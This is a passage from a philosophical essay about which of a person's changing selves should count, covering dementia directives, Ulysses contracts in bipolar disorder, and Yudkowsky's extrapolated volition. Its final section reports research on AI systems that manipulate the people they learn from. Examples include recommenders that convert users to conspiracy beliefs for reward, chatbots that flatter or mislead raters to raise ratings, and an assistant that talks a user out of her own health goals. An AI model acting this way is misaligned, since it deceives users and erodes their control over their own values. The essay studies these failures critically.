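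Relativizing the judgements makes them consistent, but Anna at 20 and Anna at 70 would still want to do different things. They could agree on every relativized statement. Anna at 70 can accept, for example, that independence is better relative to Anna at 20. Sobel describes a weak kind of convergence in which rational agents agree about what reasons each of them has, and points out that their desires could still differ to any extent. If Anna's two selves both had the pension form in front of them, they could accept all the same statements and one would still sign while the other refused.

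We might instead start from the values Anna will in fact have when she lives with the results of her choice. Bykvist raises a problem for a closely related proposal. The philosopher who could become a fiddler will prefer whichever career she chooses. Which life is best for her therefore depends on her choice, so she can't use the theory to decide unless she already knows what she will decide. The woman deciding whether to marry faces a worse problem, because whichever life she picks, the other will be better for her.

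Relative statements are more useful as reports. An adviser who tells Anna that she would choose security at 45 but not at 20 gives her accurate information and leaves the decision to her.

### Stopping at a chosen moment

We could also name a moment, such as a person's thirtieth birthday or the morning of the decision, and use the values they have then. Similarly, the law gives people adult rights at a fixed age, even though judgement matures gradually. A fixed rule is easy to check, and it stops people from picking whichever day suits them.

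Carlsmith asks "Why stop here?" of any limit on checking, but he objects only when the output of the process is supposed to make things valuable. He doesn't object to processes that people might actually run with limited resources, or to one they would be happy to defer to over their present selves. A doctor who has to act tonight can reasonably stop thinking at midnight, but it would be much stranger if what is good for the patient depended on when the doctor stopped.

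A less arbitrary stopping point is the ideal self that keeps most of what the person already values. Horne rejects this too. It isn't clear whether to count a person's values by number, by strength or by how long the person has held them, and several ideal selves may be equally close to the person's current values. Besides, we idealize because people's actual attitudes contain mistakes and confusions, so it's doubtful that closeness to those attitudes is a merit.

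Horne's own solution is that we should do what we would be told to do by the ideal self we would choose to become if we could survey them all. That self acts like a trustee, who looks after a beneficiary's interests without taking orders. Greenie may well pick the climate scientist, but she is free to pick the terrorist. People's ignorance and weak will were the reason for idealizing, so it may seem strange to let them choose. Horne answers that every candidate is already fully informed and coherent, so they choose only among options that reason permits.

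Suppose Greenie picks the scientist and soon afterwards starts living by the banker's advice. On Horne's view she may have gone wrong, even though the banker was a good candidate when she chose, because that earlier banker is no longer one of her ideal selves. A similar banker may be available now, but we would have to idealize her from Greenie as she is today, including her commitment to the scientist and everything she has put into that life. If the new banker still qualifies, Greenie may follow her. Horne therefore starts from the present moment each time the person chooses. This gives people who care about commitments some reason to stand by earlier choices, but the verdict Anna reaches at 20 will lapse as she changes, as it does on other views that start from the present self.

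### Whether there is a reason to idealize at all

A subjectivist who simply stipulates a moment also faces the objection that Enoch (2005) illustrates in *Why idealize?* with the example of servicing a watch. This objection is part of a larger dilemma that Sobel sets out. Subjectivists want a person's good to engage that person, which is an obvious reason to go by what people actually want. But actual desires give bad verdicts. Idealized desires give better ones, but if that is the only reason to use them, subjectivists are making an ad hoc change to their theory to fit judgements about value that they already held.

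Another defence, suggested earlier by Lewis, is that ordinary people idealize too. Before trusting a desire, we try to imagine vividly what it would be like to get what we want. Enoch replies that we do this because we assume, rightly or wrongly, that there are facts about value to detect. He allows for openly revising our idea of value, and Sobel observes that many well-known subjectivists have proposed this.

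Sobel's main reply is that information helps to determine what a desire is for. A woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would get. Sobel thinks that desires that survive an accurate understanding of their object are more genuinely desires for that object, so a subjectivist can prefer them without first deciding which things are good. He adds that someone who wanted to rig a theory would be unlikely to choose an idealization whose results are so hard to know. A good also doesn't have to feel alien to a person just because they don't want it yet. Visitors ask local people where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because the answer might give them new desires.

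Like the ice cream test, this is a good defence of giving people information, but it doesn't help us choose between two selves who already have it. Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked the very different roles it can play in a subjectivist theory. Correcting a self's beliefs about her options is a different task from deciding which self to listen to.

Enoch's complaint about patching is harder to answer when the patch specifies an age. Suppose a theorist picks 45 because Anna is reckless at 20 and timid at 70. Calling her reckless or timid already assumes a view about how much security is worth, and Anna at 20 would think her 45-year-old self timid as well. If the theorist instead picks 45 because it is near the middle of her life, the choice assumes no such view, but it has no connection to anything Anna cares about.

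The remaining option, which Enoch allows, is to revise the concept openly. A theorist could admit that our ordinary idea of what is good for a person doesn't specify an age, and then choose one to suit a particular purpose. Parents planning a child's education and a trustee managing an inheritance might have good reasons to choose different ages, and neither would have to claim that theirs was the correct one.

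## Dementia, mood disorder and advance decisions as test cases

Doctors and families sometimes have only hours to choose between a patient's earlier and present wishes. Many countries let people write an advance directive, a record of the treatment they would want if they lost the capacity to decide. Following it puts the patient's earlier wishes first, even if the patient now seems to want something else.

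### Margo's directive

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, and she seemed to read her mystery novel in random order and to forget people's names. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, retells the story with an addition by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who supposes that Margo, while competent, signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. If she now needs such treatment, her doctors must either override the directive or let a contented woman die.

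Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argues that doctors should follow a directive the patient wrote before developing dementia. He starts from the question of why we respect people's choices. If the reason were that people usually know what is good for them, a directive would have little force, because healthy people are poor judges of a condition they have never been in. But we also let people smoke when they think they shouldn't, and let them refuse treatment so that someone else can have it. Dworkin concludes that autonomy protects people's capacity to shape their lives by their own values. Someone with severe dementia has lost that capacity, but they exercised it when they wrote the directive, so the directive stands unless they changed their mind while they still could. He calls this precedent autonomy. He accepts that it could require doctors to let a patient die who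 is pleading for treatment, though he allows that they may have other reasons to provide it.

Dworkin argues that an earlier decision can override a present wish, using the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions. If the man needs blood and begs for it while in his right mind, doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if an accident has temporarily deranged him when he asks, and he would be appalled once he recovered, Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate his autonomy. The cases differ only in whether the man is capable of changing his mind when he asks for blood.

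This comparison shows that later regret isn't enough to justify withholding the blood, but not that incapacity is enough when no regret will follow. No regret will follow in Margo's case, because she will never recover and be appalled that doctors saved her. The Witness's competent selves before and after the derangement both disagree with the deranged one, whereas Margo will have no later competent self to agree with her earlier one.

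Dworkin's second argument, from *Life's Dominion* (1993), is about Margo's good. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a song, from critical interests, which are interests in what makes one's life a success. Margo still has experiential interests, but he thinks she can no longer form a view of what would make her life as a whole successful, so her last view on that question still defines her critical interests. By that view, more years of dementia would make her life worse.

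### Dresser's and Jaworska's replies

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that an incompetent patient's interests depend on their current physical and mental capacities. She calls it nonsense to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairments (quoted in Franklin-Hall 2024, *Remaining True to Ourselves*). A surrogate, the person who decides on a patient's behalf, can affect only the patient's present and future, so Dresser sees no use in serving interests the patient no longer has. She also points out that people may be wrong about what living with dementia will be like.

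Dworkin has an answer to the point about time. A sailor who loves his wooden boat wants it to survive whether or not he is there to enjoy it, so looking after the boat can still serve his interest when he has forgotten it. That is plausible for a boat because keeping it doesn't deprive the sailor of anything he now cares about, whereas following Margo's directive would deprive her of everything she now enjoys.

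Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of Dworkin's framework but denies that patients like Margo have lost the capacity it requires. She thinks many of them can still value things, which is more than wanting them. As Carter sets out her view, people who value something think they are right to do so, connect it with their self-worth, and care about it apart from how it makes them feel. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may value helping others or staying close to her family but be too confused to act on these values. Jaworska thinks the surrogate should then help her do so. As long as a patient can value things, her present values should guide her care, as they would for anyone whose values had changed. In later work Jaworska required even less, only the capacity to care about something in a sustained way.

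One of Jaworska's examples tests whether sympathy for Margo is sympathy for the present self. Mr O'Connor was a deeply religious man who thought it unacceptable to withhold life-saving treatment for any reason. As Alzheimer's weakened his reasoning, his religious beliefs faded, and after his wife died he said he was ready to die. His earlier self wants treatment and his present self doesn't. Someone who would treat both him and Margo may be favouring life over death rather than one self over the other. Franklin-Hall sets such cases aside for a similar reason and looks at privacy and family heirlooms instead.

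### The Status Model and its critic

Dworkin's and Jaworska's views share a structure that Franklin-Hall calls the Status Model. Only a person's present outlook counts while they can still form attitudes of the right kind, and their former values count again once they can't. Dworkin and Jaworska disagree about which attitudes are of the right kind. Dworkin requires a view of one's life as a whole, whereas Jaworska requires only values or, in her later work, cares.

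Franklin-Hall rejects the model, partly because it has the strange result that former values can stop counting and later count again. Ms Bell always wanted her heirlooms to stay in the family, but at 85, with fairly advanced dementia, she enjoys giving them to neighbours. Since she still cares about making people happy, Jaworska's version gives her old wish no weight. If by 88 she no longer cares about anything, the old wish counts again. Ms Henderson, another of his characters, always meant to keep giving money to her church but no longer understands why. It's hard to see why the weight of that commitment should depend on whether she still cares about something unrelated.

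He proposes taking one value at a time and asking whether the person is answerable for having given it up, meaning they can still understand and appreciate the considerations that once supported it. If they can, they have revised the value and it no longer counts. If dementia has removed that ability, they never really changed their mind, and the value remains theirs alongside whatever they care about now. This handles Ms Henderson's case better, because her donations needn't conflict with anything she now wants. In Margo's case, it leaves two sets of interests to weigh against each other.

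Carter gives even more weight to the present, and argues that surrogates should ask what a patient would authentically prefer given her current settled dispositions. On this view, doctors should overrule Margo's directive if a painless treatment would save her.

### Two legal standards

The law has two main standards for surrogates. Under substituted judgement, the surrogate works out what the patient would have chosen in the present circumstances if they had capacity. Under best interests, the surrogate works out what would be good for the patient, traditionally by asking what a reasonable person would want. Jaworska's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, gives the usual order: the surrogate follows a directive if there is one, otherwise uses substituted judgement, and turns to best interests only when too little is known about the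 patient's former values.

Substituted judgement is a kind of idealization. The surrogate starts from the patient as they were before the illness, adds the facts of their present condition, and asks what that person would want. A best-interests judgement can start from the patient as they are today. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model law for American states, keeps the usual order, in which substituted judgement comes before best interests. But a surrogate who reaches the best-interests stage must give "primary consideration" to what the patient communicates at the time, with or without words. Margo's evident enjoyment would therefore come first only if nobody knew what she had wanted.

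The standards partly overlap. The commission's comments allow surrogates to consider a patient's present expressions under substituted judgement too, and the section on surrogates' duties doesn't specify whether past or present wishes should prevail when they conflict. Swiss doctors must follow a directive unless it breaks the law or they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*.

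Dworkin also warned against treating a reconstructed choice as if the patient had made it. In one American case, a family persuaded a judge to end a man's treatment by arguing that he had been vigorous and loved physical activity. Dworkin thought such evidence could help show what was good for the man, but that the family could appeal to his right to autonomy only if he had actually made the decision himself. Most people with dementia have not made such a decision.

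Franklin-Hall suggests a version of substituted judgement that gives the present self more consideration, and he notes that it resembles Railton's theory. We imagine the patient as she was just before her illness, let her observe and sympathise with her present self, and ask what she would want if she were about to take that self's place. He admits that this gives the earlier outlook some priority, but he sees no alternative, because only the unimpaired person can consider both points of view.

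That is also why the reflective proposal has so few judgments to draw on in cases of dementia. When Margo signed the directive, she chose her competent self as judge. She can no longer confirm or withdraw that choice, and we can't take her silence as agreement, so the map of trust between selves includes no judgment from her present self.

Margo's case gives more support to letting the self who lives through a period judge it. She is the one who would lose her painting and her days, and her contentment is good evidence that those days are going well. The objection that contentment can be manufactured has less force here than when someone is choosing a treatment in advance, because her doctors aren't deciding whether to cause her dementia. But her contentment shows only that this period is good for her while she lives it. Her directive expresses her earlier attitude toward this period, and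 someone still has to weigh it. Jaworska argues that a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, while the present patient's survival is at stake. That seems right for Margo, but the argument depends on comparing the importance of the two interests, so it doesn't show that the present self always has authority.

### Asking in advance to be overruled

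People with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania or depression and usually regain their capacity between them. Some write a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, asking clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Unlike Margo, they will be able to look back afterwards and say whether they still agree with what they wrote.

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in late 2017. Respondents said whether they thought it was a good idea for a person to want their advance care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of the 932 people with a self-reported diagnosis of bipolar disorder whose answers the researchers used,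 77% said definitely or probably yes, 13% were neutral and 10% said no.

A follow-up question asked why, and the researchers analysed 565 of the written answers:

| View of self-binding directives | People who gave usable reasons | Said illness distorts their thinking | Said their thinking when ill can be valid | Raised practical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 463 | 89% | 2% | 14% |
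| Ambivalent | 37 | 22% | 14% | 97% |
| Against | 65 | 12% | 40% | 51% |

Supporters mostly described a definite change in how they think when ill, and fewer mentioned benefits such as a lower risk of suicide. Practical concerns included plans going out of date and relatives pressuring the people writing them. Among opponents, 40% also objected on principle, arguing for example that overruling someone in this way would violate their rights. One wrote that even when "mad" they were still human and had the right to make bad decisions.

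Being detained in hospital doesn't seem to have turned people against the idea. Of the 193 people in this group who had been detained, 85% were in favour, compared with about 80% of the others.

These figures probably overstate support among people with bipolar disorder generally. Only 5.6% of the mailing list completed the survey or a parallel one for carers, and those who did were mostly white, female and well educated. People already interested in advance planning were probably more likely to reply. Respondents also read at the start of the question that some people think such a statement is a good idea, and the question didn't mention compulsory treatment. At least one opponent was thinking of a plan to stay at home, which would keep a dangerously ill person out of hospital.

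A deeper problem is that respondents were probably fairly well when they answered. One supporter recalled that their illness had given them very different views when they were last detained. Another described suicidal thoughts returning with each episode and wrote, "I am convinced they are my true desires." So people trust their own views when well, but they may also trust them when ill, and their views when ill may even be consistent from one episode to the next.

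The well self still has some advantages as a judge. A person who has recovered several times can remember being both ill and well, compare the results of decisions made in each state, and reach the same conclusion after each recovery. If illness leaves someone unable to understand or weigh the facts about treatment, their refusal doesn't express a considered view about whom to trust. The reflective proposal therefore has more grounds for choosing a starting point in mood disorder than in dementia, although it also needs a test of capacity.

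That test has to be neutral between the selves. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, define mental capacity as the ability to make treatment decisions based on one's own fundamental values and preferences. If clinicians have to know which values are fundamental to apply the test, they must first choose between the well and the ill self, and the regress returns. A test of only whether a patient can understand and reason about the options avoids this, but some patients may still pass it early in an episode.

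Because early treatment is one of the main attractions of these directives, some theorists would let clinicians enforce them even against a patient who still has capacity. Most of the survey's respondents, however, seem to have assumed that the patient would already have lost capacity. Dworkin's example of a Jehovah's Witness who begs for blood while competent suggests they had good reason. A clinician who overruled a competent patient would be like the Russian nobleman's wife, enforcing an earlier self's wishes against a later self who can explain why those wishes changed.

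Reflection also doesn't always lead people to accept psychiatric treatment. One opponent enjoyed being manic, felt productive and thought severe depression was much more destructive. They feared a psychiatrist would press them to agree to treatment for both. Under the reflective proposal, such a person could sign a directive for depression alone.

### What the law allows

Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008 and was updated in 2020, according to the interview study *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). The writer must be at least 16, and an independent physician must confirm that they have capacity. The directive must describe when compulsory treatment should start, what it should consist of and how long it may last. But Scholten and colleagues report that legal authorisation can take more than four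 weeks, which largely defeats the purpose of treating people early. German law makes advance directives binding but doesn't let people authorise compulsory treatment on conditions they set themselves.

The American model act includes an optional clause for states that want to allow self-binding. It lets people give up the right to revoke a mental health directive during an event the directive describes, such as a particular kind of crisis. Two witnesses must be physically present and attest that the person understood the clause and chose it freely.

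In England and Wales, the *Mental Health Act 2025* provides for advance choice documents, in which people with capacity record their wishes about future psychiatric care in case they lose it. According to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026), clinicians will have to consider these documents but won't be bound by them. Camden Council, in *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025*, expects no substantial changes before 2027.

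Scholten and colleagues cite evidence that psychiatric directives in general reduce involuntary admissions, but the studies they compare from Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom examine what patients, clinicians and others think of self-binding directives. Most participants favoured these directives and worried more about practical obstacles than about whether a past self may bind a present one. We can't infer from their approval whether patients treated under such a directive do better or are glad of it afterwards.

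### When nobody has lost capacity

Unlike Margo, Anna at 70 understands why freedom mattered so much to her at 20 and can explain why it matters less now. She would pass a capacity test at either age, so we can't use the test to choose between her two selves. The law lets competent people change their minds. Under the American model act, a later instruction replaces any earlier one that conflicts with it, except under a special clause for mental health crises that people have to opt into. Anna at 20 couldn't use an ordinary directive to bind a competent Anna at 70.

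This rule settles who may decide, which is separate from what is good for the patient. Competent patients may refuse treatment that would benefit them, so the legal priority of the latest competent self is only weak evidence that this self's values determine what is good for Anna.

Franklin-Hall does give an argument about her good. He argues that people make up their minds over time, and that each new judgement starts from earlier ones and replaces them. An observer who weighed a competent person's old values against their new ones would fail to treat the new ones as a revision. He applies this even to people who drift away from an ideal without deciding to, as long as they could still reflect on it. His example is Don, who always meant to stay a bachelor but is now happy with a wife and child, and can still see what attracted him to living alone.

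By this reasoning, Anna's love of security should count once she is 70. At 20, though, she has no later judgement to replace her current one. Franklin-Hall suggests that people who expect to judge better in future should adopt the later value now, and that people who expect to judge worse should disregard it. To follow this advice at 20, Anna would already have to know whether coming to love security will be an improvement.

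## AI systems that extrapolate or serve changing values

Software now acts on people's behalf, and its designers have to decide which of a person's values it should serve. Some have proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want after idealization and act on that. Ordinary systems, such as recommenders and chatbots, learn what people like from their clicks and ratings, and can change what people like in the process.

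### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that an AI far more capable than humans should find out what we would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". The AI should extrapolate and interpret people's wishes in the way they want, and act only where the extrapolated wishes converge and don't interfere with one another. He meant this procedure (CEV) as a starting point that the AI could use to work out what humanity would like to replace the procedure with.

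The easy part of extrapolating a person's values is working out what they would want if they knew more. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in an obvious sense Fred wants box B. The clause about the people we wished we were goes beyond adding knowledge. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts others, when in fact he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If he hated less, he would be horrified by his decision, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

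This gives Fred's higher-order desire priority over his hatred, which needs a defence, as Giang's case showed. Yudkowsky partly defends it by supposing that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after Fred gave up the myths that first inspired it. A wish that lasts through learning and ageing is less likely to be a passing mood. But a love of security could last in the same way from 45 onwards and still be foreign to Anna at 20.

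The extrapolation starts from people's present minds, which Yudkowsky calls "the foothills of your current self". It can first ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more, then use that better-informed self's definition in the next round. This avoids the circularity of choosing your own judge, since asking how you would define wisdom if you were wiser requires already knowing what counts as wiser. But the first round still depends on when someone switches the machine on, which could be when Anna is 20 or when she is 70.

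The starting date matters less when an AI system extrapolates the values of humanity as a whole, because people of every age are alive at once and one person's passing mood hardly affects the result. But moods that millions share don't cancel out, so a system that started during a war or a panic would extrapolate from the values of frightened people.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the proposal, defends using everyone now living as the input, mainly for political reasons. The living are an obvious group for rivals to agree on without conflict, and the AI can add the dead later if most people's extrapolated wishes favour giving them a say. The article includes young children partly because they will live in the future the AI shapes. A reader's comment below the article objects that other groups, such as everyone who has ever lived, are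 just as easy to argue for.

The same reasoning applied to one life would put the present self first. When Anna is 70, her 20-year-old self can no longer complain. But her 70-year-old self will be able to complain about what someone did for her at 20, so by the argument for including children, that older self should have a say too.

Yudkowsky recognizes that some present minds make poor starting points. Extrapolating an infant's own wishes might produce a vastly more capable infant instead of an adult, because it is the parents who plan for the infant to grow up. People with Alzheimer's disease might turn out not to want what others would call rescue. He suggests that humanity might one day agree on a range of acceptable starting minds and require everyone else to grow into one first, as a six-year-old might have to reach 18 before deciding where to go next. He leaves that decision to the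 extrapolated majority, so the adults alive on one date would choose the starting moment for everyone else.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky defined three measures of how far an extrapolation deserves trust, and called them ad hoc:

- Spread is the extent to which the result is unpredictable, random or too hard to compute. If you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can predict, your volition about bananas is spread.
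- Muddle is self-contradiction. If you would reject a banana on getting one and complain on not getting one, your volition is muddled. Bykvist's woman who would prefer single life if married and marriage if single has the same problem.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to your current self, and how shaky the steps towards it were. At short distance you would readily agree once someone explained. At medium distance you would need long education and argument. At long distance you would find the result incomprehensible.

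Disagreement between extrapolations shows up as spread only if the system runs the extrapolations that disagree. For example, the sharpening rule described earlier takes Anna at 45 to pure independence if it starts on a good day and to pure security if it starts on a bad one. If the system has only the information that 70% of her days are good, it will give independence a 70% chance and security 30%, which is a large spread. If it scans her brain on a good day, it will predict independence with near certainty. The scan removes the spread, but the answer still depends just as much on the day.

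The system might find no spread in Anna at 20 and none in Anna at 70, yet give opposite answers for the two ages. To detect the conflict, a designer would have to deliberately feed in versions of Anna from several ages, and would then have to choose which ages to include.

Some of the conflict could appear anyway, because Yudkowsky imagines the AI modelling what a person would think after growing up for another fifty years. If the AI started from Anna at 20, she would come to love security in some of those simulated lives. He also wants predictable regret to count in advance: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". And he asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, since modern America would have appalled most Americans of 1800. The AI would therefore consider a person's later selves but not her earlier ones, because it only models how she would grow from the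 starting point onward.

Where the spread is large, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. Yudkowsky later applied this to cases with several stable endpoints, or "attractors", in a statement quoted in Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He says the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open", meaning it should preserve good-enough courses of action without picking an endpoint itself.

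That advice is sensible for a machine that sets the background rules of a society, which is mostly what he had in mind. Anna would then choose between independence and security herself. The advice is less useful to an assistant managing her pension, because money kept available for either life isn't building up for the secure one.

He also proposed that as spread, muddle and distance increase, the AI's power to make things happen should fall faster than its power to prevent them. If our very distant selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that is no reason to fill our lives with it, but it may be a reason to stop anyone from destroying it all. By the end of the essay, he doubted whether such rules belonged in the starting procedure, since they could make early mistakes hard to undo.

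### A method or a theory of value

Some of philosophers' objections to ideal advisors apply to CEV more than others. Sobel's objection that a changing person has many idealized selves who may disagree applies fully. His worry about an advisor who has to live many lives and then compare them may not apply, depending on how the machine extrapolates people's values.

One design avoids that worry by using several idealized selves. Nick Bostrom proposed a "parliament" for people unsure which ethical theory is true, in which delegates for each theory bargain and can concentrate their influence on the issues they care about most. Arbital adapts the idea to disagreements between people, so that a minority that cares intensely about animals could protect them from an indifferent majority. A designer could fill such a parliament with versions of Anna idealized from different ages and along different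 paths. Each version would have to live only one life, but it wouldn't know the others firsthand.

Someone would still have to allot the parliament's seats and write its rules, and those choices can greatly affect the outcome. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in the original parliament, where a randomly chosen delegate takes complete control if bargaining fails. If it is much easier to ruin things for others than to benefit them, a 1% faction that sincerely wants to ruin things for others can extract huge concessions. Similarly, a young nobleman who would rather burn his estates than see his older self enjoy them could extract huge concessions from that older self.

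A supporter of CEV can reply that a practical method doesn't need the precision of a theory of what makes things good, and only has to get close enough to avoid disaster. Yudkowsky takes this attitude towards the possibility that different starting procedures lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard. His response is "okay. Whatever", as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. Arbital compares the AI to someone fetching juice for two people. If there is no juice they both like, the helper can toss a coin over who gets their favourite, as long as the other person doesn't mind it.

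The reply works when the available answers are all tolerable and CEV is only a way of finding out what is good. But Arbital pairs CEV with a theory of meaning, which says that when a person uses the word "right" at a given time, it refers to the extrapolated volition of that person's brain. Anna at 20 and Anna at 70 might then mean different things by "right", as in Lewis's problem about who "we" are. The theory therefore needs a particular starting moment, the time when the person uses the word, even though the engineer can accept an imprecise one.

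### Systems that change the people they learn from

CEV is still hypothetical, but many working systems already serve people whose values are changing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and order some. This resembles a self-binding directive, except that the assistant might have talked her out of her health worries. We should expect it to do that if it learned in training that soothing people earns better ratings than nagging them.

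Engineers usually model such a system as a Markov decision process. It consists of states of the world, actions, the probability that each action in a given state leads to each next state, and one fixed reward function that scores every step. Training looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects how they evaluate things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world:

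total reward = Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t and aₜ is the action. The formula is incomplete until the designer specifies which θ to score with at each step. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by the standards of every θ the person could reach. In this report's terms, θ describes a time-slice of the person before any idealization.

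In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a believer by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His scores for each step are:

| Bob's state when scoring | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and we compare two policies over three steps.

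| Policy | Bob's initial self scores every step | Bob scores each step as he then is | Bob's final self scores every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always show conspiracies | −300 | 100 | 300 |

The middle column describes a recommender that counts each click as it comes. Over H steps, converting Bob yields −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200, and leaving him alone yields 10H. Converting him yields more when 90H exceeds 200, so from three steps onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible shift between them. If the average reward a system can get after the shift exceeds the best average without it, then over a long enough period the best policy always influences the person.

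Having Bob's natural self give conversion a much lower score would not settle the matter. If he may lower his score to get the outcome he wants, his influenced self may raise his own in response, and so on without end. This is again the problem of putting two selves' scores on one scale.

### Eight ways to choose whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. They themselves liken the initial-reward objective to Parfit's present-aim theory and list CEV under privileged reward. The other matches in this table are looser.

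| Objective | Whose scores count | Closest philosophical proposal | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Present self, with a fixed date | Locks in old values |
| Myopic reward | The current self, for the next step only | Present self, with a moving "now" | Ignores later costs |
| Real-time reward | Each self, for its own step | The self who lives the period | Rewards making people easy to please |
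| Final reward | The last self, for every step | The self who lives the outcome | Gives influence a free hand |
| Natural shifts | The selves the person would have become without the system | Later selves whose values arose without interference | Can't improve on the natural course |
| Constrained real-time | Each self, if the system leaves the natural course unchanged | The same, as a strict condition | Often permits only inaction |
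| Privileged reward | One chosen self | Ideal advisor or reflectively preferred self | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Acting on what all selves share | Often permits only inaction |

Serving the initial self is unsafe in two ways, even though a system that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to change them. First, if Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will bring him back if he drifts away. The second failure comes from Parfit's youthful wish to be a poet. A system serving that wish would push a character called Derek into poetry and keep him there, although the life would make him hate poetry. Trying to satisfy his first values would change them, and he would then score every further step at −10.

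Final reward has the opposite fault, because the system can shape the values used to judge it. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots partly resembles final reward, because people rate answers after reading them, and a system can raise those ratings by flattering or misleading the raters. The real-time objective has the same problem. It also arose without a machine in Anna's case, when she was content with a narrow life after her treatment.

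Shortening the system's planning period doesn't reliably help. A system that plans only one step ahead can't carry out a slow campaign of persuasion, but it may still choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. A longer period lets the system take the lost trust into account but also gives it time to benefit from changing people.

The cautious objectives avoid this by comparing what happens with the system to what would happen without it. ParetoUD allows a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction. From the allowed policies, it picks one that no alternative improves on for one self without being worse for another. This extends a test Pettigrew proposed for nudges, which a nudge passes if people approve of it both before and after. For Bob, only inaction passes, because his natural self objects to every conspiracy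 theory. A tutor or therapist who followed the rule could also be useless, because it would forbid any help that even one possible self disliked.

Carroll and colleagues show most clearly why none of the eight formulas can be right in every case when they keep Bob's numbers and change only the story. Diana is tired and scrolling, and a digital trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with Bob's natural self but with Diana's energized self, and a formula that uses only the numbers can't give both answers. A designer has to add a view about conspiracy theories and exercise, or about how each change came about.

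These toy examples assume that we know every reward function and what would happen if the system did nothing. But if the choice of self is unclear even with that knowledge, better measurement won't make it clear.

### Later work and the question of legitimate change

Research since 2024 has mostly kept this framework or tested parts of it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) repeats the point that an AI system's aim is undetermined until someone decides which changing preferences count. It adds that systems that learn by imitating people favour the early preferences shown in the demonstrations. It proposes governing the influence that real systems inevitably have, without promising neutrality.

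*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses Pettigrew's weights to describe an assistant that learns only from a user's history as giving all the weight to past selves and none to future selves. In the paper's simulations, anchoring more strongly to old preferences consistently lowered the population's utility, though quickly updating the system's model of its users could offset some of the loss. How much this counts against past selves depends on whose values are used to measure utility. If utility is measured by people's latest values, serving their old ones will inevitably score badly.

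Tests of personal assistants rest on a similar assumption. *HorizonBench* (2026) generates months of artificial conversation in which life events change a user's preferences, and includes the earlier preferences as tempting wrong answers. This is a fair test of whether an assistant tracks the changes, but it would count Alice's request to refuse her future orders as a wrong answer unless it treated that request as still in force.

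*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traced 1,554 sustained interests through a million records of what real users engaged with online. People kept returning to 77% of these interests, 13% faded, and 1% were short bursts that might have been passing curiosity or the start of something lasting. Some of the apparent stability may be the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe, because people can engage only with what a platform shows them. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) observes that most ways of modelling and evaluating language models don't allow for preferences that adapt.

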